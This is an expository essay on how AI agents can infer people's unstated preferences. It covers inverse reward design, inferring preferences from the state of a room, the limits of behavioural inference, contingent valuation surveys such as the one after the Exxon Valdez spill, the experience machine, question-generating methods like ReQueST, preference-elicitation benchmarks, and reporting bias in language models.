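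No real designer took part in these tests. The researchers drew the objectives at random in the first two conditions and chose the terrain values themselves in the others. The results show what the robot does if the observation model is right, but not whether people write objectives the way the model assumes.

### What the agent would have to know

To use this method, the laptop agent would need to know where its developer tested it. A record of the 500 office computers would have to include the fact that a server backed them all up every night. The agent would also need inputs that distinguish the student's laptop from those computers. If it sees only file names and sizes, an irreplaceable thesis looks like any office document, so the agent has no reason to be careful.

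Both requirements are harder to meet for a system trained on vast amounts of text and comparisons, because nobody has a full list of what stayed constant in that data. Background conditions may be the hardest case. Even if strangers didn't know each other's names on any street in an agent's training data, the agent can't treat a street without anonymity as new unless something in its inputs tracks anonymity.

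*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks the designer a series of simpler questions about candidate objectives. It still can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. The paper suggests building environments that contain the missing feature, but someone has to think of that feature first. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot collect the new environments it meets in use and ask a person about them in batches, planning cautiously until it has the answers. The robot can then learn about features nobody foresaw, provided it survives its first encounter with them and the person can judge what they see.

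### The vase that nobody broke

Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. With inverse reward design, the robot could at most infer that her request doesn't specify how much the vase matters. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, noticed that the room itself contains evidence. Alice has been walking around in it for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

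Their method asks how likely the present state s₀ would be if Alice had been acting on various possible weights θ:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) · Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ, θ).

The sum covers every history of T steps that ends in s₀. For each history, the formula multiplies the probability of the starting state by two probabilities for each step. The first, π, is the chance that Alice, with weights θ, takes that step's action. The second, T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), is the chance that the action leads to the next state in the history. The model assumes that Alice nearly always picks the best action when much is at stake and chooses almost at random when little is at stake. The robot then looks for the weights that make the room it sees most likely, and adds the resulting score to the score for its instructions.

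Suppose Alice has two equally short routes across the room, one of them straight through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, she would take each route half the time, and it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten trips. If she cared a great deal, it would almost certainly survive. An intact vase after ten trips is therefore about 1,000 times more likely if she cares a great deal about it than if she doesn't care at all.

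*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the idea in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes some effort, so an intact vase is evidence that Alice wants it that way. Dust on the vase isn't evidence that she likes dust, because it gathers whatever she wants. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Nobody has to tell a visitor not to knock it over, because someone must have cared enough to build it.

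Shah and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds:

| Situation | What the robot inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's route | Broken vases are bad | Walked around the vase |
| Toy train running on a track | Broken trains are bad, but the train's position doesn't matter | Left the train running |
| Apple trees, with two apples in a basket | Apples belong in the basket | Picked apples without being asked |
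| Train running, one of two batteries used up | The train should run, and batteries are bad | Put in the last battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

A robot that only followed its instructions failed everywhere except in an easier version of the battery task, where the instructions already covered the train. But the inferring robot succeeded partly because of help it wouldn't have in a real home. The researchers gave it a complete model of how each world worked and a hand-written list of features, and they tuned the balance between the inferred preferences and the instructions. That balance matters because people have often already arranged a room as they like it, so the inferred preferences usually favour leaving things alone, while people usually instruct a robot to change something.

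In the battery world, the robot got the right result from a partly wrong inference. Alice had used a battery to run the train, but the robot concluded that she also disliked batteries, because both explanations fit the state of the room almost equally well. The mistake was harmless there, but an agent that reasoned the same way about a village beside a shrinking forest might decide that the villagers dislike trees, when they were only burning wood to keep warm.

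The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been acting. If its guess is too short, it learns little. If its guess is too long, it still does well at inferring what to leave alone, but it underestimates her interest in apples, because someone who wanted them would have picked more than two in 100 steps.

The robot broke the distant vase because Alice would hardly ever have gone near it, so finding it intact was weak evidence that she cared about it. If someone who didn't care would break it on one trip in 1,000, it would survive ten trips 99% of the time, and finding it intact would favour caring by only 1.01 to 1. The robot avoided this vase when the researchers stopped telling it where Alice had started, because it then had to consider histories in which she began at the purple door, with the vase on her shortest route. Robots following rules that simply penalise changes to the room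 also avoided the vase.

### Conditions that took no effort

If nobody could have broken the vase at all, finding it intact would be no evidence whatever. Take a condition c that no human action could have changed, with weight w_c. Its contribution to Alice's future score is then the same whichever action she takes. The model gives the chance of each action as

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

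where Q is the total score she can expect after an action and the sum covers all the actions open to her. Adding the same amount to every Q multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. People who treasure the condition therefore behave exactly like people who don't care about it. Every history has the same probability under both assumptions, so p(s₀ | θ) is the same for every value of w_c, and the posterior on w_c is again the prior.

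Shah and colleagues mention one instance of this. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but their actions aren't the reason it does, so the method would not infer this preference. The researchers don't state the general rule, but it follows from their likelihood whenever the score is a weighted sum of features.

An intact condition is strong evidence that people value it only if indifferent people would probably have destroyed it. Background conditions rarely pass this test, because they have usually held without anyone having to protect them. Until recently, nobody could have identified every face in a crowd, so city-dwellers stayed anonymous whether or not they valued anonymity. A village is dark at night because nobody had a reason to light it. An agent that studied both places closely would find plenty of evidence that people value fences, locks and flower beds, which took effort,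 and almost none about whether they value anonymity or darkness. Options that have never existed pose the same problem, since the absence of a sleep-replacing pill doesn't show that people wouldn't take one.

An agent could sometimes learn that people value a condition by looking at other places where it is under threat. People who live on noisy roads buy thicker windows, and people with floodlit neighbours hang heavier curtains. The robot learned about the distant vase in a similar way, by considering other starting points. But learning from other places assumes that villagers care about quiet as much as the people who bought thick windows do, and it can't help with a condition that has been safe everywhere.

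The method could mislead about conditions that people can affect only collectively, because Shah and colleagues model the past as the work of one person. A city's air may be dirty because each driver adds a little pollution and none of them could clean the air alone. An agent that treated the city as one person would see that this person had kept the air dirty for decades, and would conclude that they didn't mind.

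### Forgetful or indifferent?

Both methods also assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Suppose the student has saved a thesis 400 times over three years, which is good evidence that it matters, but has never spent the ten minutes needed to back it up. Because a sensible person who valued the file would have backed it up, a model of near-rational behaviour counts the missing backup as evidence that losing the thesis wouldn't matter much, whereas a friend would assume the student forgot.

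Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't determine what a person wants from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

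The student's behaviour, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

- The student values the thesis and is forgetful about backups.
- The student wants nothing, and simply does these things.
- The student wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, including not making a backup.
- The student wants the opposite of everything in the first description, and is consistently wrong about how to get it.

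Only the first is believable, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to identify it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Every candidate must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The second and third contain little else, so they are among the simplest, while the first must also specify which actions are mistakes. Turning the first into the fourth takes only a short instruction to reverse both the wants and the planner, so the two are about equally simple. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof about reward functions, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no settled definition of a reasonable one.

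An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The assumption that Alice is nearly rational is one example, and it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, as the student does. Inference isn't hopeless, though. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions. Asking the student still requires such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is easier to accept than the assumption that they always back up what they love.

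### Learning from three demonstrations

Language models learn from text in which people often explain one another's behaviour, so they may have picked up many of the assumptions people share. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can infer a user's unstated preferences from behaviour. They added newer models in a 2026 revision.

Each test gave a model three unlabelled demonstrations of a simulated person doing household tasks, then a vague instruction in a new room, such as "Prepare an apple". The demonstrations showed several habits at once, and the model had to work out which one mattered for the request. The main tests covered 135 preferences about how to handle or store things, such as keeping perishables in the fridge, and 80 about the order of tasks.

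GPT-5.5 received accurate written records of the demonstrations and named the right preference 85% of the time. Without the demonstrations, it managed 50%. The average hides a large difference between the two kinds of preference:

| GPT-5.5's accuracy | With demonstrations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Handling and storage | 92% | 82% |
| Order of tasks | 78% | 19% |

Common sense was usually enough to guess where someone kept their food, but not the order in which they did their chores. Models that watched the demonstrations on video did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, got 58% right with the demonstrations and 23% without.

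The models were better at acting on a preference than at discovering it. For handling and storage, where the correct plan averaged about 16 actions, GPT-5.5's plans needed about six corrections when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first put the preference into words, and almost none when the researchers told it the preference. Stating the preference first also lets a user see a wrong guess before the agent acts on it.

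These tests are easier than real life in some ways. The homes are simulated, and the researchers chose demonstrations that contained the relevant habit, whereas a real assistant would have to find three useful moments in months of records. The tested preferences also affect what people do. Someone who wants fruit washed before cutting goes to the sink first, and a model can notice this. But three recordings of someone walking to work through a crowd would look the same whether they loved being anonymous or had never thought about it.

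## Asking people about situations they have never met

Someone who walks to work through a crowd may value being anonymous, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. Economists have decades of experience with questions like this because they faced a similar problem in valuing nature. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), the American economist John Krutilla argued that many people value the survival of a canyon or a rare ecosystem in itself. Banzhaf (2017) quotes him as counting the preservation of "a grand scenic wonder" as part of these people's real income. Economists call this existence value, or passive use value, and it can apply to places people will never visit.

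An economist can estimate what fishing in a bay is worth to people from what they spend on boats and fuel. But someone in Ohio who is glad that a bay in Alaska is clean buys nothing, and would behave the same way if they didn't care. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, credits Krutilla with the point that market choices generally don't reveal such values. Inference from behaviour fails here for the same reason it fails with anonymity.

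### What households would pay to prevent a spill

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The state of Alaska expected to sue Exxon, and it paid for a survey of how much the damage mattered to the American public, including people who would never go there. The survey used contingent valuation, a method in which researchers describe a specific change and ask what people would pay for it. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports that the researchers spent 18 months developing the questions, using six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the country and questioned 1,043 people, about 75% of those eligible.

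1. The interviewer spent almost half of the 40 minutes giving information, with maps and photographs. Respondents heard, for example, that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction.
2. The interviewer described a ten-year programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound and prevent another spill like this one.
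3. After hearing reasons to vote either way, respondents said how they would vote if the programme cost their household a single tax payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Each person heard one of these amounts, chosen at random, and then a higher or lower one depending on their answer.
4. Respondents explained their votes, and those who only weakly supported the programme had a chance to change their minds.

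The share of people who voted for the programme was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. From these answers, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30, or $2.8 billion across all English-speaking households. When they had a choice of method, they usually chose the one that would give a lower figure. They showed no photographs of oiled birds, counted "not sure" as a vote against, and used the median rather than the mean, which they estimated at $97. Another organisation repeated the survey two years later and got almost identical results.

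Other economists had estimated the value of the lost recreation in the sound at $4 million, according to Carson. An estimate based only on how people used the place would therefore have been about one seven-hundredth of the value in the survey. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages, in addition to the more than $2 billion it had spent on spill response and restoration.

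The survey's thoroughness also makes its answers harder to interpret. Many respondents probably first heard about murres and escort ships during the 40-minute interview. The information helped them vote sensibly, but some may have formed their opinions during the interview itself.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon paid for research into whether such answers are reliable. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in two Georgia malls what they would pay for wire nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of ponds of waste oil. Three groups of about 400 people each read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. After the researchers removed protest and extreme answers, the mean offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in every group.

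People can reasonably value the last bird less than the first. But saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean by only a tenth, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

In the same year, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a telephone survey of people in and around Vancouver (described in Bishop 2018, *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*). One group said what they would pay for a long list of environmental services, then how much of that should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and staff. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third was asked only about rescue equipment and staff.

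| Mean offer for | Started with the full list | Started with disasters | Heard only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People offered nearly as much for rescue equipment alone as others did for the whole list. Respondents valued the equipment at $123 by itself and $14 at the end of the list. Kahneman and Knetsch called this embedding and concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, rather than valuing the particular good.

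Carson (1997) defended these surveys in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He noted that the bird questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a shopper who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small quantities. He also objected that shoppers filled in the forms themselves, in 10 to 12 minutes. When he reanalysed the data without the most extreme answers, he found that people did offer more for more birds, but only about $8 for each extra percentage point of the population, on top of a base of $47.

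Carson thought the low value for rescue equipment at the end of the list was what economic theory predicts. Someone who has just paid for clean air and wilderness has less money left, and may feel they have already done enough for the environment. The medians also look less strange than the means, at $50 for all services, $50 for disaster preparedness and $25 for rescue alone. But each group had fewer than 80 people, and Bishop reports that the differences between these medians were not statistically significant.

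Carson counted over 30 tests that gave different amounts of a good to separate groups, and argued that careful surveys can usually avoid embedding. Bishop adds that embedding also occurs when people buy ordinary goods with real money, not only in surveys. He also argues that if paying for a cause gives someone a warm glow, that benefit should count.

A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reviewed the dispute for the US government in 1993. The panel took embedding very seriously but concluded that well-conducted surveys were reliable enough to give courts a starting point. The argument has continued since. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people about four sizes of oil spill in Arctic Norway and at first got an ambiguous result. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors about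 whether people's values for the parts of a programme should add up to their value for the whole.

These surveys seem good at showing that people care about something but much worse at measuring how much. The Exxon Valdez answers were at least partly meaningful, since support fell as the price rose and people who expected worse damage were willing to pay more. But an agent that has to make trade-offs needs to know how much people value one thing relative to another, and in Vancouver the value people gave the same equipment varied almost ninefold with the order of the questions.

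Timing is another weakness. Carson writes that in the years before the accident, tankers stopped using escort tugs and taking some other precautions because they seemed expensive and unnecessary. A survey would have been most useful then, but few people had any reason to commission one while the sound was still clean.

### Reversing the experience machine

Philosophers also ask people about situations they have never met, and unlike economists, they can use impossible ones. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they wanted. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life. He thought we want to do things, not only feel as if we were doing them. He thought we also want to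 be a certain kind of person and live in a world that nobody has made up for us.

Contact with reality is an example of a background condition. People asked to list what they value in their friends would not mention that the friends exist. Nozick's story removes this condition but keeps the experiences as good as before, or better, so a refusal to plug in suggests that people care about something besides how life feels. The comparison is unusually clean because it separates contact with reality from the feeling of it, and the two always occur together in ordinary life.

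Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher, tested the story by turning it round. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked students to imagine a visitor telling them that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave or stay. Different students received different accounts of their real lives:

| What the visitor said about real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
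|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

In another version, the visitor warned only that life outside was not at all like the life the student had known, and 59% chose to stay. Most should have left if people cared about reality above almost everything else, or gone to Monaco if they cared only about pleasant experiences. De Brigard concluded that many people prefer to keep the life they have. This preference, which psychologists call status quo bias, could also explain why people refuse to plug in to Nozick's machine.

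In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that about 84% of students given a version of Nozick's story rejected the machine. If his students were similar to De Brigard's, and nobody prefers change for its own sake, then 16% would choose the machine wherever they started. The 54% who left when De Brigard's visitor said nothing about real life would choose reality wherever they started, and the remaining 30% would stay where they were. On these rough figures, status quo bias makes Nozick's evidence much weaker but doesn't eliminate it. However, the two groups may not have been comparable, and De Brigard had only about two dozen answers to each of the versions in the table.

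The 30% may not be making a mistake. Someone who has spent their whole life in the machine would lose every friend they thought they had by leaving, and it would be odd to call their reluctance a bias. Economists find a similar asymmetry. Carson notes that people often want much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, in real markets as well as in surveys.

This matters for background conditions because people already live with them. A developer could ask residents of a city without face-recognition cameras whether they would accept cameras in return for shorter journeys, and ask residents of a city with cameras whether they would remove them and put up with longer journeys. If most people in both cities want to keep what they have, an agent should be slow to change either city. But the developer still couldn't learn from these answers which kind of city to build for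 future residents.

### Letting a machine write the questions

Nozick needed only one example, but an AI developer may need thousands, many about situations nobody has thought of. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020), by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and colleagues, introduced ReQueST, a method that generates them automatically. The agent learns from these imagined examples what people think of a dangerous action before it has a chance to take it.

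1. The system learns a simulator of its environment from recordings of past behaviour.
2. It uses the simulator to invent short sequences of events that should be informative, and keeps them fairly realistic.
3. A person judges the events, for instance as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The system trains several reward models on these judgments and uses them to invent more sequences.
5. Once the reward models are good enough, the agent uses them to plan its actions.

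ReQueST looks for four kinds of sequence: those the reward models score very high, those they score very low, those they score differently from one another, and those unlike anything the person has judged before. Reviewing the first kind lets a person catch bad plans that the models score too high. For example, if a faulty reward model led an agent to plan to destroy files, the owner would see that plan before the agent carried it out.

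The original tests used simulated people. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Matthew Rahtz and colleagues instead used feedback from paid contractors to train an agent to collect objects in a three-dimensional world. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary trial and error.

The value of a question depends on how much the possible answers would change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the laptop agent thinks it equally likely that the owner's other files are worth nothing or ten points of usefulness. It can measure the expected information in an answer as

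information = H(average p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here p is the chance that the owner picks clean-up A, and both averages are over the two possibilities. An answer that settled the matter for certain would contain one bit of information.

| The owner compares | Picks A if files are worth 0 | Picks A if files are worth 10 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
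| Both keep the files, A is one point more useful | 73% | 73% | 0 bits |
| A keeps the files, B loses them but is one point more useful | 27% | 99.99% | 0.53 bits |
| A keeps the files, B loses them but is four points more useful | 2% | 99.8% | 0.92 bits |

An agent that can generate all three pairs will ask about the last one. But if its simulator was trained only on data from office computers with nightly backups, every deletion it simulates will be recoverable. It can then produce only pairs like the one in the top row, so it can't identify the weight on permanent loss however many questions it asks. Its reward models might disagree strongly about permanent loss, but no sequence it can generate would reveal that disagreement, because the simulator can vary only the features it represents.

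Language models can represent far more features than a simulator trained on one environment. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people about which articles they would like to read, when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge. It then used the answers to predict the same people's decisions in new cases. These predictions were often better than those based on instructions people had written themselves or ready-made examples they had labelled. People also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

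Such an interviewer might ask the laptop owner about backups even if nobody had listed them as a feature. But it still has to come up with the question, and the owner has to imagine the situation well enough to answer. "Would you mind if strangers knew your name?" is easy to read, but it may not give someone much idea of what it's like to walk down a street where every shopkeeper knows theirs.

People tend to answer with general virtues when they aren't given particular cases. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* turns the results into 75 principles, which include being as truthful as possible, being the most friendly and invading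 privacy the least. None concerns files or accounts an AI system might damage, since people were thinking about a chatbot. One principle favours asking for clarification when a question is unclear, although annotators in Anthropic's earlier feedback data had tended to prefer direct advice. The two groups were different people, but the contrast suggests that what people recommend can conflict with what they choose in the moment.

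### When there is no answer yet

All these methods work best if people already have a preference for the question to uncover. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two American psychologists, found early evidence that often they don't. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they offered people pairs of bets like these:

- A 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
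- A 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Two bets, one safer than the other, are each worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet when they compared the two, but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair of bets in which they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people focus on the amounts of money when they price a bet, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose between bets. Their later collection, *The Construction of Preference* (2006), argues more broadly that people often work out what they prefer only when asked, particularly when the options are unfamiliar. A developer who asks for comparisons and another who asks for scores might therefore train models with opposite preferences, even if everyone answers honestly. Collecting more answers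 would reduce the random error in both models but wouldn't show which was right.

People's standards can also change while they apply them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues gave nine software practitioners a tool for grading a language model's outputs. Grading the outputs helped them decide which criteria to grade by. They added new ones when they saw mistakes they hadn't expected and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model was doing. The researchers called this criteria drift.

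Some of this drift probably comes from people discovering what they wanted all along. A person who sees an unexpected kind of mistake and says "I never wanted that" may be like the speaker in Wittgenstein's example who sees the children gambling with dice. But when someone loosens a criterion after noticing that the model keeps breaking it, the model may be shaping the standard used to judge it. Developers can look for both kinds of change by asking people to regrade the early outputs.

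The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that thinking harder in advance can't help with some choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks the reader to imagine a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but also that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul says an experience can be transformative in two ways, by teaching you something you could learn only by having it and by changing what you care about. Becoming a vampire would do both, and she thinks having a first child often does too. In such cases, she argues, people can't choose rationally by imagining how each future would feel and picking the better one, but they can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

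One objection is that people can rely on evidence from others without imagining anything. Another, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is that they can treat the value of the experience like any other uncertain fact. Someone who thought a pill replacing sleep had an 80% chance of improving their life by 10 points, and a 20% chance of making it 30 points worse, could calculate an average gain of 2 points. This seems a good reply for people considering parenthood, because millions of parents can tell them what it is like. It is much less helpful for an unprecedented option, since the 80% would be a guess.

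Other people's reports are also hard to use as evidence if the experience changed what they care about. Suppose the first thousand people to take the pill all say they are glad they did. They may have learned that a life without sleep is better, or the pill may have made them stop caring about what they gave up. A couple who now look forward to going to bed at the same time would want to know which of these had happened.

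### Agents that help people decide

In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether AI agents can help people who don't yet know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time, who can't say how deep the tread should be because they have never thought about it. The paper divides a product's features into three kinds. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, when asked. They can judge others only after seeing examples. They need an explanation before they can judge the rest, such as the difference between two similar fabrics.

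To check this, the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing the examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation. People differed a good deal in which features they needed help with, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list.

The researchers built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who behave in this way. An agent can converse with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full preferences at the start. After a conversation, its shoppers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time, and none of the five models did better than 56%.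 Some agents left important features out of their reports, so shoppers couldn't recognise the right item even when it was recommended. In other cases, shoppers hadn't learned enough from the agent to know what they wanted.

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel, and includes what it calls triggered preferences. For example, a traveller may realise they want checked luggage only when the agent mentions a flight that includes it. Asking about preferences beforehand wouldn't reveal this, because the traveller doesn't have the preference yet. The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of the user's preferences in less than 30% of cases. Triggered preferences and preferences that no available option could satisfy were among the hardest. Instructing the models to think before each step about what they didn't know made little difference.

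These agents were poor at helping users work out what they want, which a good shop assistant does every day, though newer models may do better. The tests leave out the most difficult part of the problem, which is that an agent's explanation can change what a person wants. In both, the simulated user has a correct answer from the start, and the agent's job is to make the user aware of it. A real shopper who hears a persuasive explanation of tread depth may come to want deep tread because of it. In the sweater study, the researchers counted any written preference as a success and didn't ask whether people would have said the same a week later or after a different explanation, so an agent could do well on that measure by talking people into preferences.

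### Written instructions or past choices

Even when people have preferences, they may not describe them well. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's descriptions with their choices in an experiment with 267 Americans. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the earlier choices and another the written instructions, and asked each to predict the new choices.

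| What the model received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

The difference between instructions and choices is small but unlikely to be due to chance. An AI given the same choices wrote a description that worked about as well as the choices did, so people had the information they needed to write better instructions. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the average written instructions, but two from easy questions, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, raised accuracy only to 68%. This agrees with the earlier finding that unanimous ratings reveal little about how strong a preference is.

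People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The choices predicted better for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When asked which one the agent should use, 56% of the people without a tie picked the better one, which isn't reliably above chance.

The lottery questions favoured learning from past choices because the new questions closely resembled the old ones. Ellis and Huang mention a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. A record of past bookings would help only if the traveller had sometimes paid more to avoid a long wait. If every earlier flight was direct, the record contains nothing about layovers, and a single written sentence about them would help more than the whole record.

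### Fitting the question to the concern

A plain question is usually enough to bring out concerns that people know about but haven't stated, such as the laptop owner's thesis. "Is there anything here you couldn't replace?" takes a few seconds to answer and doesn't depend on the owner's past behaviour, which may include never making a backup. An interview by a language model can cover more topics, and a contingent valuation survey can add a rough idea of how much people care. The main difficulty is deciding which questions are worth the owner's time. Past choices can save some of that time, but only for features on which the choices differed.

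When people recognise a concern only after seeing it violated, they will probably not mention it in answer to an open question, as the 75 principles for a chatbot suggest. The agent could instead show them a list of what would be left on the disk after a clean-up, or a film of a walk to work in which every shopkeeper greets the walker by name. ReQueST, the experience machine and the sweater examples all work this way. Such methods depend on a person or model thinking of the right case, and on the people asked being able to imagine it properly.

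Concerns that people haven't yet formed are the hardest to learn about, but a developer can check how much the answers depend on the method. It can change the order of the questions, ask for choices as well as prices, and ask again a week later. A trial gives people experience that a description can't. A family unsure about the household assistant with a perfect memory could try it for three months and then decide. But by then the assistant would be part of their lives, and De Brigard's results suggest that many families would keep it for that reason alone. A better test would give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group of undecided families and, after three months, ask all of them whether they would like to switch. If nearly every family in both halves wanted to keep what it had, the developer would still not know whether to offer the assistant to anyone else.

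## What language models already know about unspoken concerns

A language model could help find the right case to show people, since its training text describes far more situations than anyone has lived through. It may also be able to predict how people would react. If so, the model may already represent concerns that feedback never tested, because people have written about most of their concerns somewhere, though not as ratings of AI outputs. Privacy laws list uses of a person's face or address that legislators thought citizens would mind. Residents write to the council about floodlights, and students post online about lost dissertations. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes at length what it is like to be watched.

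A language model can also learn from text about concerns it can't infer from people's surroundings. For example, people who have lost their dark nights have complained about it, so a model can learn that darkness matters before a village that still has dark nights loses them.

### What people leave out when they write

People write for readers who already know the ordinary facts. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. People mentioned their eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this partly to Grice's maxim against saying more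 than necessary and partly to the wish to be interesting.

They also suggested that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire mentions the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but seldom the chipmunks. Writers often reveal ordinary facts indirectly. Someone who writes "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. A complaint that nobody can see the stars since the warehouse opened implies that the sky used to be dark and that somebody minded the change.

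Reporting bias should therefore do the least harm to concerns about things that people have lost and complained about losing. It is more serious for conditions that have held everywhere, and for people who write little. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests the second problem with 400 requests for help, based on situations documented in United Nations and human rights reports. A refugee without papers might ask how to feed a family without mentioning the law that restricts them, because living under that law is part of everyday life. When the researchers had leading models write such requests, the models stated the restriction outright, hid it too well or wrote from an outsider's point of view. One likely reason is that outsiders wrote most of the models' training text about such lives.

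### Do larger models fill the gaps?

Early results were mixed. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models could partly correct for people's tendency not to mention ordinary events, but overestimated how plausible very rare events were. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), the colours that small models associated with objects matched the biased text more closely than human perception. The models did worst on objects that come in only one colour, whose colour writers rarely mention.

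Larger models did much better at naming the typical colours of objects. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) points out that "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. The older model RoBERTa accordingly completed a sentence about the colour of most bananas with "green". The researchers tested models on 198 objects with one typical colour. Choosing the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name gave the right answer 44% of the time, and RoBERTa managed 43%. After seeing five examples, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 82% and Google's PaLM scored 81%.

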